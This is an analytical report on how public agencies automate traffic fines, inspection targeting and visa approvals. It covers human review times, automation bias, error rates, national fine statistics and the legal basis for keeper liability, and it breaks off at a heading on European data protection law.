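# Automated fines, inspection targeting and licensing decisions by public agencies

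## What the machine decides and what a person decides

Public agencies fine drivers, inspect factories and restaurants, check cargo, and rule on building permits and visas. In many countries software now does part of that work. Cameras measure speed and read number plates, statistical models rank firms by their predicted chance of breaking a rule, and processing systems approve straightforward applications. Some of these systems use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past cases. Many others apply fixed rules written by officials. The Dutch system for traffic fines, for example, has generated penalties automatically since 1990.

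A decision is automated if it has legal effect on a person or firm and software determines its content, whether or not an official's name is on it. In individual human review, a person looks at the evidence in one case and can change the outcome before the decision takes effect. The two can be hard to tell apart because an agency can automate part of a decision and leave the rest to its staff.

### Five steps

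The work can be split into five steps: detecting a fact, selecting the cases to pursue, deciding the outcome, notifying the person or firm, and hearing objections. Software can take over any one of these steps without taking over the others.

| Step | Speeding fine (Netherlands) | Factory inspection (typical scheme) | Visitor record (Canada) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting | Camera measures the speed and photographs the vehicle | Inspector finds violations on site | Tool reviews the application |
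| Selecting | Software filters the camera records | Software ranks factories by risk | Tool separates routine files from complex ones |
| Deciding | Official judges the photographs; a tariff sets the amount | Inspector or agency | Tool approves eligibility in routine files; an officer decides the rest |
| Notifying | Software generates and sends the fine | Agency writes to the firm | Department writes to the applicant |
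| Hearing objections | Public prosecutor, then a judge | Agency, then a court | A court, if the applicant asks |

People play a narrow part in issuing the Dutch fine. CJIB's *besluit n.a.v. WOO-verzoek van 20 oktober 2023* (2024), the state collection agency's reply to a freedom-of-information request, describes the process. A system named Pre Intake registers, filters and enriches the records. The agency's own investigating officers then assess the photographs from fixed cameras and average-speed checks and establish the offence. Police officers do this for mobile radar.

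DSP-groep's *Evaluatie Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften* explains that once the data are in the system, software generates the penalty and sends it. This is an administrative penalty, a fine that an agency imposes without a court and that stands unless the recipient objects. The amount comes from a fixed tariff, regardless of earlier offences or personal circumstances. If nobody has identified the driver, the registered keeper of the vehicle gets the fine, a rule known as keeper liability. The officer therefore decides little more than whether the pictures show the vehicle committing the offence. A person considers anything else about the case only if the keeper appeals.

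In factory inspections, the agency selects a factory before it detects any violation. A labour inspectorate that uses a scoring tool gives each factory a risk score, a number that ranks it by its predicted chance of a violation. Inspectors visit factories near the top of the list. The score doesn't establish that a factory broke the rules, and the agency learns of a violation only when an inspector finds one on site.

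That difference matters legally in the Netherlands. The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024), accepts automated risk selection in supervision without a specific statute. Its conditions include examining the risk of discrimination beforehand and having a person make a meaningful assessment afterwards. A government answer published by the lower house of parliament, the Tweede Kamer (2025), relays the same advice for the tax, benefits and customs services. They may question the person concerned on the basis of the selection, but consequences may follow only after a person has handled the case.

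In visa work, software and officers each make part of the decision. *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, from Canada's immigration department (IRCC), gives the example of the visitor record, a document that lets a visitor extend a stay. A tool sorts applications by complexity, sends complex ones to an officer for full review, and approves the eligibility of routine ones by itself. An officer then runs the security and criminal checks on every applicant, makes the final decision, and can overturn the tool's finding on eligibility. The tool never refuses an application or recommends refusal. Its rules come partly from officers and partly from machine learning on past files.

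### Three arrangements

For the person affected, the deciding step matters most. Either no person saw the case before the decision took effect, a person confirmed the software's proposal, or a person decided with the software's help.

In Canada, IRCC automates every approval decision for some types of application, including admissibility and the final outcome, using rules that officers wrote. In the Netherlands, the authorities designed a periodic comparison of the vehicle register with insurance and roadworthiness records to establish offences with no human involvement.

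People commonly confirm the violations that traffic cameras detect. In New Orleans, staff of the contractor Verra Mobility review the camera records and verify that a violation occurred, and police officers then approve or reject each proposed citation, according to *Management and Operations of the Traffic Camera Safety Program* (2026), a report by the city's inspector general.

An official who decides with the software's help starts from the file. IRCC sorts study-permit applications by complexity and the expertise they need, attaches notes, and leaves the whole decision to an officer. Even if the rules stay the same, officials in this arrangement can start merely confirming the software's recommendations. In 2017 the police in Durham, England, introduced a tool that classed suspects as having a low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say but frequently followed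 the tool, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees data protection in the EU's own institutions. The paper uses a borrowed term, "quasi-automation", for this and advises agencies whose staff rely heavily on recommendations to treat the system as if it ran without human involvement.

Technical writers often use a different vocabulary, set out in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). A human "in the loop" approves each decision, one "on the loop" monitors and steps in on exceptions, and one "over the loop" sets objectives and reviews overall performance. Only the human in the loop is certain to have seen a given driver's photograph. The UK data protection regulator, the ICO, draws a similar line in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (ADM is automated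 decision-making). Under that guidance, a person's involvement counts only if it comes before the decision takes effect and the person has the authority to change the outcome. Designing the system does not count, and neither do occasional spot checks, because they leave some decisions unchecked.

### Errors, and who bears them

Discussing mistakes requires three terms. The base rate is the share of all cases examined that involve an offence. A false positive is a case that the system flags although there was no offence. Precision is the share of flagged cases that involve an offence.

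Suppose a camera system examines 100,000 drivers, of whom 1,000 are committing an offence, a base rate of 1%. It catches 95% of the offenders and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. (The figures are invented.)

| | Offence | No offence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 950 | 990 | 1,940 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 98,010 | 98,060 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Precision is 950 out of 1,940, or 49%. If nobody checked its output, a system that clears 99% of innocent drivers would still send more than half of its fines to innocent people. With 10,000 offenders among the same 100,000 drivers, the same equipment would flag 9,500 of them and 900 innocent people, and precision would rise to 91%. An agency can therefore infer little about a camera's fines from its accuracy without also knowing the base rate.

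The harm from a mistake also depends on the kind of decision. Someone who is wrongly fined has to act to get the fine cancelled. New Orleans once programmed its school-zone cameras with a single school board's calendar, though many charter, private and parochial schools kept other dates. The New Orleans Office of Inspector General found that drivers received tickets on days when the school was closed. It also found that the city dismissed these tickets only if somebody reported the date, so drivers who simply paid lost the money.

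Inspecting a law-abiding factory by mistake takes some hours from both the factory and the agency. Ranking a dangerous factory too low is probably the worse error. The workers there do not know the list exists, so they cannot object to the factory's place on it.

People who wrongly receive an approval benefit from it and do not appeal, so appeals give an agency some idea of how many of its fines are wrong but almost no idea of how many of its approvals are. The harm from a wrong approval falls on others, such as the later occupants of an unsafe building. Canada's rule that the tool may only approve protects applicants from automated refusal, but it does not prevent wrong approvals, which the officer's later review has to catch.

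### What a signature leaves out

Many citations carry an officer's name under a statement that the officer has reviewed the images. In early 2011, Baltimore found that about 2,000 of its red-light citations might bear the signature of an officer who had died the previous September (WBAL-TV, *Dead Baltimore Officer 'Signed' Citations*, 2011). The police blamed a computer fault at the camera company and said that internal copies named the officer who had actually reviewed the images. That may well be true, but it also means that software was placing the signatures and that a driver could not tell from the citation who had reviewed the images, or whether anyone had.

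The time officers spend on each ticket is better evidence. Baltimore's inspector general later calculated that the contractors sent the police 2,500 tickets a day and that two officers spent about three hours on them, or nine seconds a ticket, which the inspector general judged inadequate, according to *Baltimore, Maryland Inspector General Blasts Lack Of Camera Oversight*, an article on the site TheNewspaper. WYPR (2015) reported that a city council committee put the time at six to nine seconds, with officers working overtime after a full shift. The police department's own figure, in *Some Baltimore Speed Cameras Shuttered After Errors*, was 1,000 to 1,200 citations per officer per day. That would allow 24 to 29 seconds each over eight hours, or nine to eleven seconds over three hours of overtime, which is consistent with the other two estimates.

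Many errors seem to have got through. The consultant URS put the error rate of Baltimore's speed cameras in 2012 at more than 10%, about 40 times what officials had claimed, according to Reason's *Baltimore Secret Audit Found Speed Camera Error Rate 40 Times Higher*. In the Baltimore Mayor's Office's *Statement On Reports Of Secret Audit Of City's Speed Camera Program* (2014), a spokesman called the audit inconclusive but confirmed that the city had taken the cameras offline because of errors.

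The New Orleans data are newer and much finer, since the system stamps the time at which an officer approves each successive citation. Police policy there requires officers to review 60 to 80 citations an hour, or 45 to 60 seconds for each. New Orleans Office of Inspector General compared that with the time stamps on more than 300,000 citations for 2024:

| Time on one citation | 2017 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|
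| Under 30 seconds | 88% | 92% |
| 10 seconds or less | 58% | 68% |
| 3 seconds or less | 5% | 23% |

The video of a violation lasts 12 seconds, so in at least two-thirds of cases the officer cannot have watched all of it at normal speed. The hourly quota did not prevent this, because an officer could meet the minimum of 60 citations in ten minutes by spending ten seconds on each.

One defence of such speed is that the contractor's staff have already checked the record, and a clear photograph of a car beyond the stop line may need only a glance. The inspector general accepted that most citations reaching the police were probably accurate, and counted only about 300, or one in a thousand, that the city later dismissed for reasons such as a misread plate. That count is a minimum, because it leaves out every wrong citation that the recipient paid without complaint, and supervisors rechecked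 only about 100 approved citations that year.

The share of proposals that officials reject is another clue to how carefully they review them, but it means little without an independent estimate of the system's precision, based on a sample that somebody has examined slowly. In the invented example above, a careful reviewer would reject 990 of 1,940 flagged cases, about half, so a rejection rate of 1% would mean that reviewers were approving nearly everything. If the system were 99% precise, 1% would be the correct rejection rate.

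Agencies do not always disclose even how often staff disagree with a tool's recommendations. The UK Home Office uses a tool to recommend the next action to consider in immigration cases. In a case before the Information Commissioner's Office, the department explained that staff accept or reject each recommendation and have no targets for either. The absence of targets removes one source of pressure on staff, but it does not show how often they disagree with the tool.

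What the official sees on screen also matters, because a reviewer shown only a proposed outcome and an approve button has little basis for disagreeing. EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) calls for plain-language reasons for each output, a confidence score and an override button that is easy to reach. It also calls for a maximum workload per shift, whereas New Orleans sets a minimum.

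### Automation bias

Even an official with enough time may accept a wrong proposal because of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes two forms of this bias, acting on wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system failed to flag. The report cites a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They corrected fewer of the wrong labels when a correction took extra effort, and also when they thought well of AI. Effort matters in a fines office, where approving may take one click and rejecting may require a reason.

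How often people follow incorrect algorithmic advice varies with the people and the task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) put the rate at 9.0% among the general public and 3.9% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. The study did not test whether people miss what the system leaves out. Incorrect advice also affects experts. EDPS cites a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with AI suggestions, and their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong.

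*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites a more troubling result for any safeguard that depends on review. Sele and Chugunova found that human monitors were less likely to step in when recommendations were least accurate, which is when an agency most needs them to.

The bias is not universal. The same study cites early experiments in which people turned away from an algorithm after seeing it err, even though it still did better than the human alternative. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes research by Stevenson which found that judges in Kentucky first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations and then drifted back towards their old practice. Judges have a standing that a police officer on overtime with an hourly quota lacks. One of the conditions for real oversight listed in *Data Governance* is that people working to a throughput target can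 override the machine without harming their careers.

None of these percentages applies directly to a fines office, where one person may approve hundreds of near-identical cases in a shift, but an agency can measure its own rate. The EDPS suggests planting false cases among the real ones, where this can be done without affecting anyone, and recording how many the reviewers catch and how fast. It also suggests occasionally testing how the same staff decide without seeing the system's proposal.

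## How many fines are issued without a person looking at the case

Official statistics usually break traffic fines down by offence or region, and sometimes by whether the police stopped the driver. None of the totals below separates fines that an official reviewed from unreviewed ones, so one can only estimate the number of unreviewed fines, by combining the totals with what agencies have disclosed about their procedures.

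### The Netherlands

Dutch figures come closest to a count of fines issued without a person looking at the case. According to CJIB's *Overtredingen 2025 Wet administratiefrechtelijke handhaving verkeersvoorschriften (Wahv), ofwel Wet Mulder*, the authorities imposed 7,570,861 traffic fines in 2025. They imposed 6,981,580 on a number plate and 589,281, or 7.8%, after an officer stopped the driver. In 2024 the total was 7,913,692, and 6.5% followed a stop.

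The other 92% also include cases that a person looked at. A warden who notes the plate of a badly parked car produces a plate-based fine too, and officers assess the photographs from speed cameras before a fine goes out, according to CJIB's description of its own procedure. Speeding and red-light offences made up 5.7 million of the 2025 fines, about three-quarters, and most of these presumably came from cameras.

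Any fines issued with no human involvement are probably in CJIB's "other" category, which held 1,367,338 fines in 2025. If CJIB's total includes fines from the automated register comparisons for insurance and roadworthiness, they are in this category. Four offences that CJIB itemises (seat belts, helmets, hand-held phones and bicycle lights) account for 352,727 of the category's fines, so at most 1,014,611, or 13% of all Dutch traffic fines, came from the register comparisons. The real number must be well below that, because the remainder also includes all the other offences that CJIB does not itemise, and officers will have recorded many of those themselves.

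### From camera file to notice in France

The French agency ANTAI runs a centre in Rennes that processes the offences detected by the country's traffic cameras. Each detection becomes a case file, and if the file passes the checks, the agency sends a notice to the vehicle's keeper. According to ANTAI's *Rapport d’activité 2024*, cameras generated just over 20.9 million files that year and the agency sent 14.1 million initial notices. The second figure excludes notices sent to other drivers named by keepers, which would count the same offences twice.

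In May 2026, ANTAI's *Documentation* page still listed the 2024 report as the latest. The French government's *Contrôle de la circulation et du stationnement routiers*, an annex to the state accounts for 2025, gives newer totals.

| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Camera case files | 20.9 million | 21.8 million |
| Initial notices | 14.1 million | 15.2 million |
| Notices divided by files | 67% | 70% |
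| Official ratio, French plates | 73.6% | 74.5% |
| Official ratio, plates from partner countries | 69.9% | 73.7% |

Dividing notices by files gives 67% for 2024, which is the share of all detections that led to a notice. ANTAI reports 73.6%, which is also correct but measures how well the system handles the files on which it could reasonably have acted. This ratio covers only French-plated vehicles detected by speed cameras. Before dividing, ANTAI adds to the number of files an estimate of how many unrecognised plates were French. It then removes several groups of files, including those on emergency vehicles less than 50 km/h over the limit and those in which it moved a vehicle between the heavy and light categories.

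Cars from partner countries, which share registration data with France, do not explain why the crude ratio is lower than the official ones. The official ratio for these countries is also higher than the crude one, and an average of the two official ratios cannot be lower than both. The possible explanations are the files that ANTAI takes out, the red-light and level-crossing cameras, and cars from countries that share no data.

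Foreign plates used to lower the share of files that led to a notice far more than they do now. In *contraventions*, a written question to the interior minister, Le Fur cited national audit court figures showing that 61.5% of all files led to a notice in 2013, compared with 76.5% of those on French vehicles. That 15-point gap had narrowed to about six points by 2024. France had three partner countries in 2013 and now has 20.

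The 6.8 million files that produced no fine in 2024 should not all be counted as false positives. Delahaye (2013), in *L’agence nationale de traitement automatisé des infractions (ANTAI)*, a report for the French Senate's finance committee, listed the usual reasons for dropping a file: motorcycles photographed from the front, dirty plates, and several vehicles in one picture. In most such cases somebody probably was speeding, but the centre could not be certain which vehicle it was. Officers also discard photographs that are too poor to prove the offence, according to an official description published by the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of parliament. But the third of files that produced no fine does not show how often officers reject what the software proposes, because software can drop a file before anyone sees it and the totals do not separate the two.

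Cameras accounted for about half of the road offences counted in France in 2024, or 14.2 million of 27.6 million, according to the national road safety observatory's *La sécurité routière en France* (ONISR, 2025). Most of the rest reach the centre in Rennes as electronic tickets, which a police officer, gendarme or municipal agent enters on a handheld device or a computer. ANTAI automates everything after that, but a person has already decided that there was an offence. In 2024 the centre received 13.5 million electronic tickets and sent 12.6 million notices. ANTAI attributes the gap of roughly 7% mainly to cancellations after data-entry errors.

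### Who looks at the French photographs

French official sources differ slightly on how camera files are reviewed. Delahaye wrote in 2013 that the police and gendarmes at Rennes view every photograph, and that their validation triggers the notice. A circular from the Ministère de la Justice gives a similar account, in which software reads the plate and searches the vehicle register, and police and gendarmes then establish the offence.

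According to an account from the system's early years, also published by the Assemblée nationale, the software rates the reliability of its own plate reading, and a person always checks when an error is likely. Taken literally, that means nobody checks the plate when the software rates its reading as reliable. The accounts are compatible if officers look at every picture to confirm the offence but re-read the plate only when an error is likely.

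The evidence since 2013 is indirect. ANTAI's help page for motorists, *What does the Automated Road Traffic Enforcement Centre do?*, describes an automatic search of three databases followed by a notice in the post. It mentions no reviewer, but this is weak evidence that there is none, because such a short page leaves out a great deal. ANTAI's report for 2024 describes work on AI tools to help the officers at Rennes with the photographs that are hardest to interpret, so officers evidently still examine some photographs. They probably still see every one, as they did in 2013, but this has not been established.

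A rough calculation can at least test whether it is possible:

seconds per file = reviewers × working hours per year × 3,600 ÷ files

The number of reviewers is the least certain part of this estimate. Delahaye put the total staff of the Rennes centre at about 450, including private contractors' employees, and about 60 people only opened and scanned letters. The number of reviewers must therefore have been much smaller. The table assumes 1,600 working hours a year and uses the volumes for 2024.

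| Full-time reviewers | Seconds each, if they see all 20.9 million files | Seconds each, if they see only the 14.1 million that become notices |
|---|---|---|
| 450 (everyone at the centre in 2013) | 124 | 184 |
| 100 | 28 | 41 |
| 50 | 14 | 20 |

ANTAI's partners in the police and gendarmerie would need about 36 full-time reviewers to spend ten seconds on each of the 20.9 million files. They would need about 163 at 45 seconds per file, the fastest pace that police policy in New Orleans allows. A centre of this size could therefore quite feasibly have people view every photograph, as claimed, if each look is brief, but this calculation doesn't show whether it does.

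### Belgium, Spain, Virginia and Australia

Belgium has the highest count for its size. The federal police recorded 10,102,839 traffic violations there in 2025, 8.39 million of them for speeding, according to newmobility.news' *New record for traffic violations in Belgium* (2026). The number of fines issued may be lower. The article attributes the volume to enforcement that relies almost entirely on automated detection, but it does not describe how a detected violation becomes a fine.

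Spain's traffic authority, the DGT, imposed 6,106,354 fines in 2025, according to *Spain dishes out record 6.1 million traffic fines, with Andalucia hit hardest* (Woodward, 2026). The figure excludes Catalonia and the Basque Country, which run their own traffic enforcement, and all fines issued by town authorities. Woodward doesn't give a national total for camera fines, but reports that cameras in Andalusia produced 959,592 speeding fines, 27.8% of the national total. That implies about 3.45 million camera fines for speeding nationwide, or 57% of all DGT fines. A single average-speed camera in Granada province accounted for more than 166,000.

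The Virginia State Police collected 2025 figures from 49 agencies that run speed cameras in school zones and highway work zones. Carscoops reported totals of 957,780 violations, 607,899 successful prosecutions and $54.1 million in civil penalties. About 37% of the violations did not end in a successful prosecution. Like the French third, this is not a rejection rate, because some of those cases may have failed an officer's review while others may have ended in a dismissal or an unpaid penalty.

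The best national figure for Australia is from WhichCar, which reported, citing the Australian Financial Review, that automated systems issued more than 80% of fines for speeding, red-light, phone and seatbelt offences in 2024. Victoria's Department of Justice and Community Safety publishes quarterly data on camera fines, broken down by site for fixed cameras. It also reports that well over 99% of vehicles passing a fixed camera keep to the speed limit. Because fewer than 1% are speeding, even a rare fault that affected law-abiding drivers could produce a noticeable share of the fines.

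Speeding allows the fairest comparison between countries. Using round population figures, the annual number of offences per 1,000 residents is about 700 in Belgium, 300 in the Netherlands and 200 in France. In the part of Spain that the DGT polices, it is about 90 from cameras alone. These rates depend on enforcement tolerances and equipment as well as driving, so they do not show that Belgians drive worst. In 77% of the Belgian speeding cases, the driver was no more than 10 km/h over the limit, so a slightly higher tolerance would remove millions of cases. In 2025, recorded violations rose by 16.7% in Wallonia, where the authorities had been catching up on average-speed checks, and by 4.5% in Flanders, which already had a dense network. In France, the number of camera notices fell by 15.8% in 2024, and ANTAI attributes most of the decline to trouble keeping cameras working.

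On the question of who makes the decision, the evidence is much thinner than on volume:

| Place and year | Official count | Human involvement | How firmly known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands, 2025 | 6.98 million fines on a plate | An official confirms camera cases; none in register comparisons | Firm for cameras; for registers, known from the design |
| Netherlands, 2025 | 0.59 million fines after a stop | An officer decides | Firm |
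| France, 2025 | 15.2 million camera notices | An official confirms | Explicit in 2013, indirect since |
| France, 2025 | 12.9 million electronic-ticket notices | An officer decides | Firm |
| Belgium, 2025 | 10.1 million recorded violations | Unclear for camera cases | Only the method of detection is known |
| Spain, 2025 | 6.11 million fines, about 3.45 million from speed cameras | Unclear for camera cases | Only the volume is known |
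| Virginia, 2025 | 957,780 recorded violations | Unclear | Only the volume is known |
| Australia, 2024 | More than 80% of four kinds of fine | Unclear | Only the share is known, at second hand |

### From automatic detection to an estimate of unreviewed fines

The Australian statistic from WhichCar separates fines "issued by automated systems" from fines issued by police officers. It does not cover what happens to an image after the camera takes it, so it does not show how many fines were issued without a person looking at the case. In the Netherlands, officials assess the camera photographs, so treating the share of fines detected automatically as the share issued without review would be almost entirely wrong there.

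An official who has seen the photograph has not necessarily looked at the case. At Rennes, software matches the plate to a keeper before an officer confirms that the vehicle committed an offence, and nobody asks who was driving. Delahaye reported that recipients contested nearly 20% of French camera notices, in two-thirds of those cases to name another driver. So roughly one notice in eight went first to someone who said another person was driving. A more careful look at the photograph would seldom have prevented that.

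France and the Netherlands have disclosed enough for a rough estimate of how many fines no person reviewed. The estimate starts from a 2024 total of 22.3 million, made up of 7.9 million Dutch fines, 14.1 million French camera notices and about 301,000 notices that ANTAI sent to French companies for failing to name a driver. By law, a company has 45 days to name the driver. After that, the Rennes centre records a new offence, for which the fine is usually €675. Because this offence is triggered by a missed deadline, there is no new photograph to assess, and an officer may or may not look at each case.

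If the official accounts are correct and officers see every camera photograph in both countries, the only fines that might have gone unreviewed are French fines for failing to name a driver and Dutch fines from register comparisons. The Dutch fines numbered at most about 1.0 million in 2024, and the two groups together came to no more than 1.3 million, so the unreviewed share is between zero and 6%.

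If French officers no longer view every photograph and open only the files that the software marks as doubtful, most of the 14.1 million French notices could have gone out without a person seeing them. The maximum number of fines issued this way would then rise to 15.4 million, or 69%.

The lower range is much more likely. It rests on an explicit statement to the French Senate and on CJIB's description of its own procedure, and the throughput calculation shows that the French claim is feasible. The high figure would require France to have changed its practice without announcing it, and the only evidence for that is an old account of plate reading and a help page that doesn't mention a reviewer. Even the lower range favors the agencies by counting a three-second glance, of the kind found in New Orleans, as a review.

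The estimate does not apply to Belgium, Spain, Virginia or Australia, where anywhere from none to all of the camera fines could be issued without human review. These totals exclude fines from Russia, China, India, Brazil, Turkey and the Gulf states, which also use traffic cameras on a large scale.

In July 2026 Léaument, a member of the French parliament, complained that the lack of detailed public data made it impossible to assess ANTAI's reliability independently. In *Transparence, fonctionnement et garanties entourant les traitements automatisés*, Léaument asked the government for five years of figures on misread plates, duplicate fines, data-entry errors and successful challenges, and for any independent audits. The request did not include the number of files an officer opened, which would narrow the estimate most.

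## Finding legal authority for a fine and giving people a way to contest it

Most of the fines counted above never come before a judge. For such a fine to be binding, a legislature has to settle in advance what a criminal court would decide case by case: whether the act was an offence, who committed it, how severe the punishment should be and whether the evidence is sound. Countries do this differently, and their choices determine how much officials can still decide and drivers can still dispute.

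### The Dutch Mulder Act

Before 1990, the Dutch authorities could only offer a speeding driver a settlement. If the driver ignored the offer, as many did, the state had to issue a summons and hold a hearing with a prosecutor, a judge and a clerk. The Mulder Act moved minor traffic offences from criminal into administrative law and shifted the burden of starting proceedings to the driver, who now has to pay unless he or she appeals.

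An advisory committee recommends which offences belong in the scheme. According to DSP-groep's December 2025 report, the first full evaluation of the Act, an offence must be ethically neutral, objectively verifiable and free of injury or damage. These conditions remove most of the questions that call for judgement, such as motive and harm to a victim, and the fixed tariff removes sentencing, so the remaining decisions are well suited to automation.

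The Act has largely achieved its aims. The state eventually collects 93% of the fines, and the criminal courts have far less work. Van Oosten (2026), then justice minister, told parliament in the letter *Maatregelen verkeersveiligheid* that the evaluation had found the system robust and effective but had criticised the late-payment surcharges and the level of the fines.

The CJIB officer who checks the photograph and formally imposes a camera fine does not have to ask whether the driver was to blame or had a justification, although a criminal judge would have to. A driver who was rushing an injured child to hospital therefore gets the ordinary fine and has to raise the emergency on appeal.

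The daily comparison of the vehicle register with insurance and roadworthiness records comes closer to full automation. The appeal court at Arnhem-Leeuwarden, the highest regular court for these fines, used to hold the resulting fines invalid because it understood that the system fined everyone it found and nobody looked for special circumstances. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2016 that the power to impose a fine does not depend on such a search.

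DSP-groep describes the process differently from the appeal court. It says an algorithm generates the data, but an officer of the vehicle authority, RDW, always judges whether to impose the fine. If that holds for every case, Dutch register fines should not be counted as unreviewed. The 301,000 French fines for failing to name a driver would then be the only ones in France and the Netherlands that might be unreviewed, and the upper end of the more likely estimate would fall from 6% to about 1.3%. The RDW officer may still check very little, since the law requires so little.

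A fixed tariff treats everyone alike, but it also prevents officials from correcting a tariff that is too high. Dutch traffic fines have risen by more than 220% since 1994, while consumer prices have risen by about 70%. The fines are now about 30% higher than comparable criminal fines. Governments raised them partly to fill budget gaps. Justice minister Van Weel (2026) told parliament that the 10% increase in 2024 consisted of 5.7% for inflation and 4.3% as a policy choice, which brought in about €37 million.

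In three cases in the summer of 2026, judges in the central Netherlands found the 2024 and 2025 increases in traffic fines disproportionate and cut the fines to their 2023 level. Other judges have upheld the increases, and the appeal court has upheld the 2024 one. A driver who wants to challenge the tariff therefore has to challenge the regulation that also sets millions of other fines.

### Keeper liability and *Falk v. Netherlands*

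CJIB staff told DSP-groep that Dutch enforcement is so efficient because of strict keeper liability. The Act originally allowed a fine on the keeper if the driver's identity "could not" be established on the spot. In 1997 parliament changed this to "has not been", so that officers would not have to investigate. The courts nevertheless kept the older test, under which a fine on the keeper is valid only if there was no realistic opportunity to stop the driver. They assume there was no such opportunity unless the keeper raises the point.

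A keeper who was not driving can escape the fine on three statutory grounds. The keeper can show that someone used the vehicle against the keeper's will and that the keeper could not reasonably have prevented it, produce a written commercial rental contract of at most three months, or prove that the vehicle had already changed hands. A signed statement from the actual driver is not enough. The appeal court refused the rental exception to an owner who had let a car through SnappCar, a private car-sharing platform, because the rental was not commercial. Outside these exceptions, a prosecutor can still annul a fine as unreasonable, for instance if a thief was using the number plates.

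The European Court of Human Rights examined this arrangement in *Falk v. Netherlands* in 2004. The driver of Falk's car had failed to give way to a pedestrian at a crossing. Falk said that an acquaintance had borrowed the car and that the two had since fallen out, so there was no practical way to recover the fine from the acquaintance. Falk argued that the fine violated the presumption of innocence.

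The Court rejected the complaint. It relied on its 1988 judgment in *Salabiaku v. France*, which permits presumptions against accused people within reasonable limits, depending on what is at stake and whether they can still defend themselves. The Court considered the state's interest in road safety, which would suffer if offences recorded by technical means went unpunished. It also took into account that Falk could appeal, either by invoking one of the exceptions or by arguing that the police could have stopped the car.

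This reasoning has a gap, because a person can disprove a presumption, but Falk would have had to pay even if he had proved beyond doubt that somebody else was driving. The Dutch rule makes more sense as a duty of the keeper to answer for how others use the car. That duty is defensible when the fine is modest and the keeper chose the borrower and can ask for the money back, but it is harder to defend in a case like Falk's, where the keeper could not ask for it back.

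The defences on which the Court relied are also weaker when a camera records the offence. A keeper can argue that the police could have stopped the car if an officer was at the crossing, but not if the camera was unattended. Surcharges for late payment have also increased. In 2004, they were 25% and then 50%, so an unpaid fine could grow to 1.875 times the original amount. Since 2011, it can triple. *Falk* is still good authority for keeper liability in principle, but a court that repeated its balancing exercise today would have to give more weight to the keeper's interests.

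Keeper liability also depends on an accurate register. In *Romet v. Netherlands* (2012), a thief had used a stolen driving licence to register 1,737 vehicles in the victim's name, and the victim was charged the resulting fines and taxes. The Court found a violation of the right to private life because the authorities had not invalidated the licence once its owner reported the theft. But it accepted fines based on register checks, as long as the recipient has a chance to explain why the fine is wrong.

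### Other ways to make a fine valid

France kept traffic offences in its criminal law and lets a fixed fine settle the case. Its Constitutional Council accepted keeper liability in 1999 only because the keeper could rebut the presumption, a stricter condition than the one in *Falk*. Russia's Code of Administrative Offences says the accused need not prove innocence, but it makes an express exception for automatically recorded offences, where the owner has to show that somebody else had the vehicle. The authorities issue the decision without the owner present, as an electronic document signed electronically by an official.

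| Place | Legal form of a camera fine | A keeper who was not driving |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Administrative penalty | Pays, with three narrow exceptions |
| France | Fixed fine under criminal law | Pays unless the keeper proves theft, force majeure or that somebody else drove |
| Germany | Regulatory fine | Is not liable for speeding; the authority must identify the driver |
| Russia | Administrative penalty | Pays unless the keeper proves that somebody else had the vehicle |
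| Virginia | Civil penalty | Can rebut the presumption with a sworn statement |
| New South Wales | Penalty notice | Pays unless the keeper names the driver or could not reasonably have found out who it was |

Germany is the important exception, because punishment there requires personal guilt. Its cameras photograph the driver's face, and the authority then has to match the face to a person. This takes more work and some drivers escape, but it shows that a country can run speed cameras without keeper liability, which weakens the argument that offences would otherwise go unpunished.

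Virginia's speed camera statute treats a police officer's sworn certificate, based on an inspection of the images, as sufficient initial proof of the offence. In principle, an officer therefore reviews every case that the state prosecutes, but experience in Baltimore and New Orleans has shown that such reviews can be cursory.

Legislatures also reduce the work of proving that a device was accurate. New South Wales' *Road Transport Legislation Amendment (Automated Seatbelt Enforcement) Act 2023*, for example, adds seatbelt offences to the list for which the governor can approve a device, and makes photographs from approved devices admissible in court. A photograph that a speed or toll camera took for another purpose can also be used as evidence of a seatbelt offence. The transport agency must deal with the offence under the law, for instance by issuing a penalty notice, and cannot just send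 a warning. Under the state's main road transport law, a driver who disputes the device's accuracy needs evidence from somebody with specialised knowledge, and few people will pay for an expert to fight an ordinary fine.

German courts apply a similar rule to "standardised measurement procedures". If the police used a type-approved, calibrated device according to its instructions, the court accepts the reading, less a tolerance, unless there are concrete signs of an error. Drivers therefore had to point to a specific fault, but for years the authorities often withheld the data that might have revealed one. In November 2020 the Federal Constitutional Court left the presumption of accuracy in place but ruled that the right to a fair trial includes access to relevant measurement data outside the case file, if the driver asks in time. The ruling helps only if the data exist, and in 2023 the same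 court rejected a complaint by a driver who wanted devices to store their raw data.

Legislation can also treat a computer's output as an official's act. Australia's federal Migration Act lets the minister arrange for a computer program to make certain decisions and deems each one to be the minister's own. Without such a clause, an automated decision may not legally count as a decision. In *Pintarich v. Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a majority of Australia's Full Federal Court held that a computer-generated letter about a tax debt was not binding, because no official had gone through the mental process of reaching a conclusion. The taxpayer, who had relied on the letter, therefore could not hold the tax office to it.

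Germany has allowed fully automated administrative acts since 2017, but only if another law permits them and the authority has neither discretion nor a margin of judgement. Traffic fines fall under separate legislation, which gives the authority discretion over whether to pursue an offence, so they would not qualify even if the 2017 rule applied to them. The Netherlands first removed the discretion through the tariff and keeper liability, which left little that required an official.

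### European data protection and AI law

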